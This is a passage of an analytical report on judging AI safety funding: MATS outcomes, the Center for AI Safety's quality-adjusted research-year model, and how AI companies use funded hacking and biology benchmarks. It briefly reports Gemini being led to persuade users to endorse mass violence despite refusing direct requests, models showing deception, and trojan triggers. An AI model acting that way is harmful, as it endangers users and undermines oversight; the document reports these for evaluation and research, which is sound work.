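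Donors also disagree about which jobs should count. Many alumni work on safety at the companies building the most powerful AI systems. Some donors think those teams are the best place for a safety researcher, while others worry that the work speeds the companies up. Alumni in capabilities work are a clearer problem for a donor who wants AI development to slow down. The 2024 MATS survey found 56 people working on alignment and, with the late replies, three on capabilities. For the two groups to cancel out, the average capabilities researcher would have to do about 19 times as much harm as the average alignment researcher does good. That is unlikely if people's effects are similar in size, but one exceptionally productive engineer could do that much harm. The programme is also responsible only for the harm from people who would not have gone into capabilities work anyway.

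Alumni count as successes in a headcount even if they aren't sure that their change of career was for the best. One respondent to the 2024 survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and put the chance that this change was good at less than 70%.

The 2025 interviews also cast doubt on the value of adding more junior people. The organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, so they hired only people who needed very little supervision. They expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete AI safety research programmes in 2026. If the shortage of supervisors is what limits hiring, additional graduates may add much less than earlier ones did.

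Participants vary so much in quality that a programme's total impact may depend on a few of them. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, another training programme, expects that the best three in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Arb named Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, as apparently the most impactful of the eight people whom AI Safety Camp plausibly brought into the field. However, it did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, because it thought this would be too difficult.

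MATS has some evidence on the quality of its fellows. Mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four main cohorts from 6.0 to 9.0, with no sign of a decline. But mentors choose their own fellows, and their ratings for different abilities rise and fall together, which suggests that the ratings reflect a general impression. The average could also be stable because mentors judge each cohort by the standard they have come to expect.

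A count of newcomers also leaves out the benefit to mentors. According to Kidd, several MATS mentors credit the programme with making them better at leading research, among them Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models. An AI Safety Camp organiser had heard the same from people who led projects there. Those project leaders were already in the field, so Arb's method doesn't count them among the camp's results, even though employers told MATS that they most lacked people who can supervise others.

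## The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs training programmes, released a set of models that estimate how many quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) a field-building programme adds per million dollars. The models weight researchers by the value of their work instead of counting them all equally. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers four student programmes, and a companion analysis covers a prize, a workshop and a social event for people who already work in machine learning.

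The Center meant the estimates to inform its decisions but not settle them, and most of the inputs were guesses made after "a short moment of thought". But a reader who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the result changes, which is hard to do with a grade or a testimonial.

### What counts as one QARY

One QARY is a year of full-time research by a scientist of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means getting AI systems to withstand inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them. The modellers multiply any other year of research by a series of weights:

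| Factor | What it measures | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *h*, labour | Time spent on research | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks |
| *s*, scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour's work in this kind of job | Research scientist |
| *a*, ability | Value of an hour's work by someone this able | Average machine learning researcher |
| *r*, relevance | Value of the topic for safety | Adversarial robustness |
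| *p*, productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | At the peak |
| *v*, time discount | Value of research done at a later date | Research done today |
| *k*, staying in AI | Chance that the person still works in AI | Certain |

A participant's expected QARYs are the product of these factors, added up over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *v*(*t*) × *k*(*t*) d*t*

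Scientist-equivalence and ability are outside the integral because the modellers hold them constant over time. They then add up the QARYs of all the participants, once with the programme and once without it:

cost-effectiveness = (QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it) / cost in millions of dollars

The Center's own example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, graduates in two years and works until year 60. Every other factor is 1, so with the programme each student produces

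0.02 × (60 − 2) = 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.

Without the programme, the students would work on topics with a relevance of 0 and produce no QARYs. The programme therefore adds 10 × (1.16 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs, or 11.6 / 0.2 = 58 QARYs per million dollars.

The assumption of zero is generous because it credits the programme with every student's entire career. If half of the students would have taken up adversarial robustness anyway, the result would be 29.

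### The Atlas Fellowship, step by step

The Atlas Fellowship gave selected high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential programme on clear reasoning, with some material on AI safety. The modellers started from the simple example and brought in the realistic inputs one group at a time:

| Inputs added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 130 | 15 |
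| Career chances and type of job | 350 | 39 |
| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 340 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 43 | 4.7 |

The programme's budget was $9 million. At 1.16 QARYs per student, a total of 130 QARYs implies about 110 students. The budget therefore comes to a little over $80,000 per student.

The next row accounts for the steps between a summer programme and a research job, such as a relevant internship and admission to a leading PhD programme. It also weights different jobs, with a professor counting as ten scientists and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. These inputs more than double the Atlas estimate, partly because of generous assumptions. Atlas's organisers had been too busy to discuss the numbers, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure, and assumed much better prospects for Atlas students who skipped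 a PhD than for similar students elsewhere.

The jump from 39 to 340 comes almost entirely from relevance, since the average Atlas student's ability is only about 1.1. The modellers evidently believed that Atlas would move its future researchers to much more useful topics. A reader asked whether this was because those students would otherwise have done no useful AI work, but doesn't seem to have received an answer.

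The last row divides Atlas's total by about 70. The same step divides the Center's figures for undergraduate programmes by about 50, and its figure for a university student group, which includes PhD students, by only 20. Atlas's figure falls the most because high-school students take longest to begin research.

### What a year of delay costs

Most of that fall comes from the time discount. In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so research done *t* years from now has a weight of 0.8 to the power *t*. After eight years, roughly when a current third-year university student would finish a PhD, the weight is about 0.17, so one research year now is worth about six then.

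Adding only this discount to the simple example reduces each student's 58 possible years of research to the equivalent of 2.9 years. The programme's result falls from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9. If the students could not start until year six, the result would be 1.2.

The Center discounts future research so steeply because new research topics often grow exponentially, and a newcomer has more influence in a field of three researchers than in a field of 300. It guessed that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI systems, had begun a year earlier, the field would now have 20% more researchers. It also considered a discount rate of 30% plausible, which would make one year of research now worth about 17 years of research done eight years from now.

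Others think the most useful safety research can't be done until there are more advanced AI systems to study. The Center replied that future systems would probably resemble today's language models, which already showed forms of deception, and that tests and benchmarks would remain useful even if the technology changed. Each side could be right about some research topics, but the model uses one rate for all of them.

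The Center treats a year of research now as worth six years of research eight years from now, while someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would treat it as worth only 0.23 of a year. The choice of discount rate changes the four student programmes' absolute results much more than their order, because most of them produce researchers at about the same time. Only the student group moves much in the ranking, from first at very high discount rates to joint last at very low ones. Comparisons between students and working researchers are also sensitive to the rate, because working researchers can change topic immediately.

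### A gap of 6,000 times

The table combines the results for students and professionals. It also includes two hypothetical events and two baselines in which a donor pays a talented researcher to study trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
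| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
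| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the model, the social event is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. Nearly all of that gap comes from cost, since Atlas cost about 1,700 times as much and added less than a third as many QARYs.

The model assigns a slightly higher value to one person's attendance at a conference social than to one student's place on the ten-day Atlas fellowship. In the model, the social adds about half a QARY for each of about 310 attendees, at a cost of about $17 each, while the fellowship adds about 0.4 QARYs per student, at a cost of more than $80,000 each. The modellers' rough count of attendees at the social included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

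One reason is that each professor counts as ten scientists, so the 310 attendees have the weight of about 680 scientists. Another is that the attendees were already doing research, so productivity, departures from AI and the time discount reduce the estimate by a factor of about 14, compared with 70 for Atlas. However, the model assumes that the social changed people's research only slightly. A reader who examined the code calculated that attendees' average relevance rose from 0.206 to 0.257, and found even this surprisingly large for a social event.

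Nobody measured that rise of 0.05. If the true rise was a hundredth as large, the social would add 290 QARYs per million dollars, which is less than the undergraduate stipends but still about 60 times the Atlas figure. The programmes at the top of the table would therefore still rank above those at the bottom even if the guess about relevance was very wrong, but a much smaller error could reorder the programmes in the middle.

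Even if the social was as cost-effective as estimated, a donor with $9 million couldn't fund 1,700 more and expect the same result from each. The table shows the average return at one budget, not the return on an additional grant, and the Center acknowledged that socials scale less well than workshops or prizes.

The comparison with the baselines is also weak because the baseline for a scientist includes the cost of employing that person, but the student programmes get credit for decades of later research without paying for it. In the simple example, the programme produces 11.6 years of research. If safety donors paid for those years at the baseline's price of $500,000 each, the cost would rise from $200,000 to $6 million and the result would fall from 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 2. As with AI Safety Camp's cost per researcher, leaving out the salaries makes sense only if somebody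 other than safety donors pays them.

### Guesses, professors and priorities

Several readers asked where the numbers came from, and one asked which main inputs were the Center's own views and which were evidence from the programmes. Discussing the professional programmes, the modellers said they had asked people with direct experience of each programme which topics participants worked on before and after it, then multiplied those estimates by the Center's own ratings of the topics. They called the process "far from perfect" and hoped to survey participants in future.

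The reader who had asked was not satisfied, because it was still unclear why the people with direct experience believed what they did. The reader argued that a method for turning intuitions into decisions may help the organisation that has the intuitions, but gives outsiders little beyond the intuitions themselves. The modellers also pointed out that the assumed changes in relevance differed by a factor of only about two between the professional programmes, whereas cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. That explains the ranking, but it doesn't show that the changes were really so similar. A programme that redirected 100 times as many people as another would deserve a very different place in the table.

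The weight of ten for a professor also affects the estimates for the student programmes. In the model, a new PhD graduate counts as about 0.67 of a scientist, averaged over the jobs the graduate might get. A 5% chance of becoming a professor would account for 0.5 of that. The modellers defended a similar ratio, which values a scientist at ten PhD students, by arguing that scientists' jobs are hard to get and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But citations are a poor guide to value, and a professor may have less time for research than a scientist.

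Relevance reflects the Center's priorities more directly than any other input. The Center rated trojans at 10 and power aversion, which concerns AI systems that avoid seeking power, at 100. The hypothetical power aversion prize is the Trojan Detection Challenge with a different topic and $15,000 less in awards, and the model's estimate is 9,900 for the prize and 390 for the Challenge. The Center estimated that the difference between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's impact by a factor of 1,000. The modellers considered it an advantage that the model showed the effect of such disagreements. A funder with different priorities can use the formula but would be unwise to rely on the Center's results.

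The written analysis gives students different average abilities and assumes the researchers in the two baselines are ten times as able as the average. Another reader found an ability of 1 in all the code's parameter files and in the output, and asked where the 10 came from. No one seems to have replied. The value may have been somewhere the reader didn't look, but it affects both baselines a lot. If the scientist's ability were 1, that baseline would fall from 170 QARYs per million dollars to 17, slightly below MLSS.

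The model assigns no value to work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, because the QARY counts only research. The Center suggested that a funder could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other kinds of benefit, but didn't propose one. Leaving other benefits unvalued is a particular problem for Atlas, whose aims went beyond AI safety research.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of staff at Coefficient Giving, reports some independent evidence about these programmes from a survey the funder ran in 2023. It surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of 329 respondents, 82 named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, and six named Atlas. This supports the model's ranking only weakly, because many more people pass through university groups than the 110 or so in an Atlas cohort, the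 survey did not compare costs, and Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the programmes themselves.

The same account includes a result of Atlas that the model would not count. While teaching at the fellowship, Aric Floyd met the colleague who later recruited Floyd to present videos about AI for 80,000 Hours. Floyd was an instructor and the job isn't research, so it adds no QARYs.

### AI Safety Camp in the same unit

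In the comments on the outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton made a rough conversion of the camp's results into QARYs. Holton took the assessment's cost of $30,000 for each new researcher and assumed that each would do ten years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted research:

10 QARYs / $30,000 ≈ 333 QARYs per million dollars

Holton thought this was similar to the Center's figure for MLSS, but that figure is 19. The closest entry in the table is 340, for undergraduate stipends.

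Another commenter replied that 333 was much too high. With a 20% discount, even an endless career adds up to only about five years of present research, so nobody could contribute ten. The Center's model also gives research engineers only a tenth of a scientist's weight. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5, guessed that half of the newcomers would become scientists, and counted the rest as zero:

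333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 QARYs per million dollars

Newcomers also need time to become productive. Holton estimated that a three-year delay would halve the figure again, to about 38. The result would be 96 at $12,000 per researcher, the lower end of the assessment's range, and 19 at $60,000.

All these versions assume that camp alumni have average ability and work on topics as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the Center rated their topics at 10, as it did trojans, 38 would become 380 and the camp would rank above the undergraduate stipends. A donor therefore can't use the conversion to judge whether the camp is better than the programmes in the Center's table, although it shows how quickly the discount reduces a reasonable-looking estimate.

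### Research years when AI systems do some of the research

QARYs measure research done by people, and there is no obvious way to count the growing share that AI systems now do. Suppose a researcher with AI agents can do in a day what used to take a week. The Center measures ability relative to other machine learning researchers, who have the same agents, so the day still counts as one day. That works for comparing two people in the same year, but it doesn't show the growth in what each of them produces.

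An evaluator could include that growth in the time discount. If AI raised each researcher's useful output by 25% a year, the increase would cancel the 20% discount (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and a research year in 2031 would be worth as much as one in 2023. The Atlas estimate would then be far higher.

The opposite adjustment is at least as plausible, because AI systems may improve so much that many people have nothing to add. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving article expected that perhaps half of those who begin studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The commenter would already give less priority to programmes for beginners.

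In the model, an evaluator can represent this by ending the integral early. With a 20% discount, constant productivity and careers that start in year two, the programme in the simple example would lose about half of its discounted value if people stopped contributing to research in 2028, five years after the Center's analysis. A student who could not start until year six would contribute nothing.

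The author agreed that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students, but had seen many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of becoming involved. Someone else replied that high-school students sometimes do so too. Neither gave figures. If they are right, the Center's model overestimates how long young people take to contribute, and how quickly they start matters more to a programme's value than anything later in their careers.

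In a different reply in the same discussion, a commenter challenged the unit itself, arguing that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research and most comes from helping others understand the situation and what they could do about it. Many people in the field would disagree, but an evaluator who accepts even part of this argument has to count the policy and communications work that the QARY leaves out.

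### Later models

The Center does not seem to have published an updated version or answered a reader's question about whether the results had changed its choice of programmes. The model has not become a standard tool for funders. Coefficient Giving's team for capacity-building, its term for field-building, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The article's author still has no rigorous method for comparing such work with research or policy work, and relies on intuition and colleagues' views.

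In 2026, a university student went further than the Center and tried to estimate how much a career in AI safety reduces risk. In the student's calculator, a new graduate has about 3.6 years to work before general-purpose AI as capable as people arrives. These count as 1.7 quality-adjusted years because junior researchers produce less. The student assumed that each doubling of all safety research to date lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%. With the default settings, the student would have to donate about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good as a safety career would.

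The student had found no measurements to support the 5%, and the Center had limited its estimates to research years to avoid this kind of assumption. Commenters also noticed that the calculator had no setting for harmful research. The QARY has a similar gap, because the lowest relevance in the Center's examples is zero.

Other evaluators have chosen easier things to measure. In *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen began with videos because anyone can watch them and the viewing figures are available, whereas technical research is harder to assess. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response to their work, gives the formula:

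quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*f × *Q*m

The three *Q*s are weights for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its fit with the evaluator's aims. Dividing by the cost gives viewer-minutes per dollar. The first half of the formula is much more reliable than anything in the Center's model, but the weights are again judgements. If each could reasonably be twice as high, the result could be eight times as high. A donor also can't use this unit to choose between funding a video and funding a researcher unless someone decides how many viewer-minutes are worth a QARY.

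In the discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel suggested that few people make such estimates because AI changes faster than most areas of global health. Opinions about what is cost-effective therefore change faster too, and each estimate is useful for less time. Chen wrote there in April 2026 that Manifund had no more such analyses on the way, though Chen wanted others to produce them.

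FutureSearch does not use a common unit. One of its forecasts estimates the chance that a government institute, a standards body or a leading AI company will take a costly, documented action because of a project's results. This forecast does not measure how much good the action would do, but outsiders can later check whether the action happened, which is not possible for the estimate that the NeurIPS social produced 150 QARYs.

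## Funded benchmarks and tools: measuring use by AI companies

AI companies now publish long accounts of the tests they run before releasing a model, so outsiders can sometimes check whether anyone used the research a funder paid for. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals for benchmarks of AI agents suits this kind of check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and an agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Companies or governments later used at least three of the funded benchmarks in their tests.

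### The benchmark programme

Open Philanthropy opened the RFP in November 2023, offered $300,000 to $3 million per project, and closed it in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. It wanted early warning of agents that could replace people in major professions, cause destruction on a large scale, or greatly speed up research, especially on AI itself. It looked above all for three properties:

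- construct validity, which means that a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure
- consequential tasks, the hardest of which would take a human expert at least a few hours
- a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as models improve instead of jumping from very poor to fairly strong

Open Philanthropy's stated aim was agreement among experts, not use by companies. It wanted high scores to make sceptics take near-term dangers more seriously and low scores to reassure people who were worried, so that policymakers could base safety requirements on the consensus. The direct test would be to ask sceptical and worried experts for forecasts before and after they saw the results. No such survey of the funded benchmarks seems to have appeared. Use by companies is an imperfect substitute, because a company can run a benchmark without the results changing anyone's mind.

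The RFP took up much of the funder's technical budget. In late 2024 an outsider reviewed the funder's public database, which listed $28 million of technical AI safety grants for that year, and classified 68% of the money as evaluations and benchmarking. Funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022. A staff member agreed with most of this but pointed out that the year had two months left and some approved grants weren't in the database yet.

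The outsider also worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived but that no one would act on the results. The staff member replied that people may put more effort into safeguards once they can see what a model can do and how fast capabilities are improving. If so, an evaluator should eventually be able to find decisions that a funded benchmark changed.

Coefficient Giving, the funder, gave a very short account of results in its 2025 call for further proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*. It reported that testers had already used several of the benchmarks on leading models before the models were released. The call named LAB-Bench and Cybench and added that testers had used other tasks privately, but it didn't include how many projects had failed or gone unused.

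Grant announcements from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures cover 13 of the grants, worth about two thirds of the $25 million:

| Subject | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 5 | $7.9 million |
| AI research and other science | 4 | $4.0 million |
| Biology | 1 | $2.9 million |
| Software, office work and data science | 3 | $2.1 million |
| All | 13 | $17.0 million |

Three of the 13 grants, worth $6.7 million, or 39% of the $17.0 million, went to the groups that made the benchmarks discussed below. This share is a minimum, since companies may have used other benchmarks without saying so.

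### Five grades of use

"Adopted" can mean very different things, so it helps to rank the evidence:

1. Someone cites the benchmark or tool.
2. A company or government runs it on a model.
3. The result appears in a release document, such as a system card, in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks.
4. The result changes a decision, so that the company or government does something it would not otherwise have done.
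5. The company or government builds it into routine practice and uses it on one model after another.

A paper may even cite a benchmark to criticise it. *ExploitBench* (2026) cites CVE-Bench, one of the funded benchmarks, partly to explain that CVE-Bench has simpler targets and that its tasks have no gradual scale of difficulty. The top two grades also aren't always reached in order, because a company can run a test on every model for years without the score ever affecting what the company does.

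### Cybench

Two sources confirm the funding for Cybench. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records a grant of $2,937,000 through the RFP, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support. The benchmark consists of 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret string. The fastest human team took between two minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. The best of eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and without hints no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

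The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes soon began testing models before release. Their reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), and on OpenAI's o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), both include Cybench. Given ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 45% of them at least once, while the best comparison model solved 35%. That is 18 tasks against 14. The standard error of o1's score, which shows how much it might vary with a different choice of tasks, is

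√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08,

or about eight percentage points, so the gap between the models is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking in general. The institute also had experts from two US security agencies read the transcripts and comment on how realistic the tasks were.

Coefficient Giving says the American and British government institutes both used Cybench and LAB-Bench, but the published scores all come from the American institute. The British institute gave o1 a different set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Both institutes shared their findings with the companies before release and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release, so these reports don't show that Cybench changed a decision.

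Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reported that Anthropic also used Cybench. By April 2026, however, Anthropic had concluded that the benchmark no longer provided enough information about the best models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model had solved all 35 of the challenges it was given in each of ten attempts.

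The same document describes a decision of the kind the staff member had hoped for. Because of the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic restricted access to selected partners who would use it to secure their systems. In explaining this, Anthropic emphasised that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic had come to use Cybench routinely, but the benchmark seems to have had little to do with the access restriction, the most important decision reported alongside its score.

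It's also unclear how much of Cybench exists because of the grant. The award is dated July 2024 and the paper came out in August, with 27 authors, so much of the work must have come before the award. The team may have started in the expectation of being funded, or the money may mostly have paid for later work. A second funder can claim some credit as well. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, Schmidt Sciences sponsored the competition in which Cybench later won one of three $50,000 first prizes. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.)

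### LAB-Bench and CVE-Bench

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, created LAB-Bench. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records a grant of $2,946,250 in March 2024. The public version of LAB-Bench has 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical tasks such as reading DNA sequences or interpreting tables in papers. The US AI Safety Institute used part of the benchmark to test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By Coefficient Giving's count, Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories tested.

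In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists a harder, open-ended version of LAB-Bench's questions about laboratory protocols among its tests for dangerous capabilities. FutureHouse's successor benchmark, *LABBench2* (2026), also makes models write their own answers, and their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench.

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks in which agents attempt open-ended tasks, so multiple-choice questions were an awkward fit for its RFP. It was willing to fund benchmarks that were expensive to run and needed human graders, if that made them more realistic. A company with a few weeks before a release is likely to prefer a benchmark that is quick to set up and score. If evaluators judge the programme only by whether companies use its benchmarks, they will tend to favour the more convenient ones over the more ambitious ones.

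Open Philanthropy gave $800,000 to Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois for hacking benchmarks, and the group thanks both Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences in *CVE-Bench* (2025). The benchmark tests whether an agent can exploit serious, publicly known flaws in web applications. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists scores of at most 12.5% for the original agents in March 2025 and 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI used the first version of CVE-Bench, even though researchers had already found problems with how it measured success and released corrected versions.

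GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a category that requires extra safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had placed the previous Codex model below that level. OpenAI had a CVE-Bench result when it made this decision, but it had other hacking tests too. An evaluator could start by comparing the two models' CVE-Bench scores. If the earlier model did almost as well, CVE-Bench can't explain why OpenAI treated them differently. A better method would be to ask OpenAI's staff whether they would have made the same decision without the CVE-Bench result, which Coefficient Giving is in a good position to do.

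### Founders Pledge's claims of adoption

*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. One was $63,000 for the EvalEval Coalition, which had designed a standard format for recording test results so that people can compare them across models and companies. Founders Pledge reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted the format.

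That could mean CAISI stores all its results in this format, has tried it once, or has only recommended it. Founders Pledge gives no details and cites no CAISI document, so the public evidence doesn't reach even the second grade. An evaluator could find out more by emailing CAISI.

CAISI had already adopted the format when Founders Pledge announced the $63,000 grant, which pays for a public website where people can read and compare results. The adoption is therefore a reason to think well of the coalition's earlier work, but a later evaluator should not count it as a result of the grant.

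Another claim by Founders Pledge would reach the fourth grade. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This again happened before the $500,000 grant, and the account is the funder's rather than Google's. But anyone with access to both versions of Gemini could check the claim by repeating the test.

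| Funded work | Known or claimed use | Highest grade supported | Value for testing leading models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US institute; Anthropic | Routine practice | Very little |
| LAB-Bench | US institute; OpenAI, in a modified form | Release document | Some, in harder versions |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | Release document, perhaps a decision | Little, at 90% |
| EvalEval format | CAISI, according to Founders Pledge | Funder's claim only | Not a test |
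| FAR.AI persuasion test | Google, according to Founders Pledge | Changed decision, if the account is right | Unclear |

### When a benchmark stops being informative

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. The Cybench team intended their benchmark to stay relevant for years, but the best score rose from 17.5% to 100% in at most 20 months. Scores on newer tests are rising too. ExploitBench cites a best score of 20% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real software flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%.

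A saturated benchmark may still have been a good grant. Open Philanthropy wanted early warning, and anyone who watched Cybench scores climb got some. A perfect score is also evidence that a model can do at least this much, though it doesn't show how much more it can do. What matters for judging the grant is how long the benchmark was informative and whether something else would have done the same job:

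cost per useful month = grant / months of informative use that would not otherwise have happened

If the whole Stanford grant went on Cybench and all 20 months count, each month cost about $147,000. If somebody else would have released an equally good public benchmark six months later, only six months count, and the cost rises to about $490,000 a month. (Both figures are too high if part of the money paid for other work.)

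Funders need to plan for this. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $3,390,000, spread over three years, for a benchmark covering every stage of a cyberattack (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*). That is about three times as long as scores on CVE-Bench took to rise from 12.5% to 90%. A version released early and then extended would probably be much more useful than a finished one in 2028. AISI, the British institute, already works roughly this way. It has built progressively harder tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

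### Why use can mislead

A company may choose tests that suit it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities helps to justify releasing a model with few safeguards, while a high score advertises the model's capability. For example, o1 outperformed the other models on Cybench, but on the easier British challenges it solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. A company that published only one of these results could have made o1 look either more or less capable than its rivals. This doesn't prove that companies choose tests this way, and Anthropic openly dropped a benchmark that its model had mastered.

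Companies may also use a benchmark for reasons the funder wouldn't like. For example, a company may use a software engineering test to build a better product. One critic complained that at least two of the RFP's grants went to professors who develop agents. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that its benchmarks would accelerate dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits outweighed it. An evaluator who counts every use as a success assumes this judgement was right.

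Some of the AI companies that use funded benchmarks and tools are also donors. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, including projects from FutureHouse and the University of Illinois. The fund's donors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. A company's use of a test is weaker evidence that the test is good if the company helped pay for it than if the company had no connection to it.

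Counting uses can also make a programme look worse than it was. Companies and governments keep some tests secret, partly so that models can't learn the answers in training. If Founders Pledge is right about Google, the company built its own test instead of adopting FAR.AI's, so a count of users would miss the most valuable result in the table.

But many of the users could have managed without the grants. OpenAI and the British institute had their own capture-the-flag tests before Cybench, although these weren't public. A free benchmark probably makes more difference to universities and small governments, which can't easily build one, than to the large companies whose system cards are easiest to search.

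### Safety scores that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raised a different problem: a model may do better on a "safety" benchmark simply because it is more capable. They gave each model a general capability score, based on the main pattern in its results across many ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely this matched its results on safety benchmarks. One measure of the match is the rank correlation,

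ρ = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and each *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. If five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the top two have swapped places, then ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Many popular safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

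The three benchmarks from the RFP are less open to this because they are meant to measure capability, and a high score on Cybench is not reassuring. Open Philanthropy had excluded tests of models' values and of whether they refuse harmful requests. But if scores on a hacking benchmark correlated very highly with general ability, the benchmark would still be less useful, since a company could predict the result without running it. A funder could check this correlation from published scores at almost no cost. For a test like FAR.AI's, which measures what a model is willing to do, a low correlation would be a good sign.

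In the comments on *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the announcement of the 2025 call, one reader dismissed AI companies' safety policies as "safety-washing" and argued that tests like Cybench couldn't lead to any useful decision. A member of the funder's staff replied that such tests are useful but imperfect evidence, and that they need to become harder before anyone relies on them. The staff member didn't see companies as the main audience for the results, or think that voluntary policies should decide which models companies release in the long run. By that standard, a government rule that depends on a funded test would be much better evidence of success than another mention in a company's system card.

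## Manifund's early grants: the value of funding a project first

By the time a new organisation achieves anything important, other donors have usually paid for most of its work, so the first donor can't easily show what their grant achieved. Manifund has made early grants like this since 2023, through regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons for many of the grants but not the results.

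In 2025, Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* reviewed six of the grants. Richardson had just joined Manifund's staff and described the verdicts as low-confidence.

| Grant | Amount from regrantors | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, AI safety research | $143,200 | Good: first funding for a new team |
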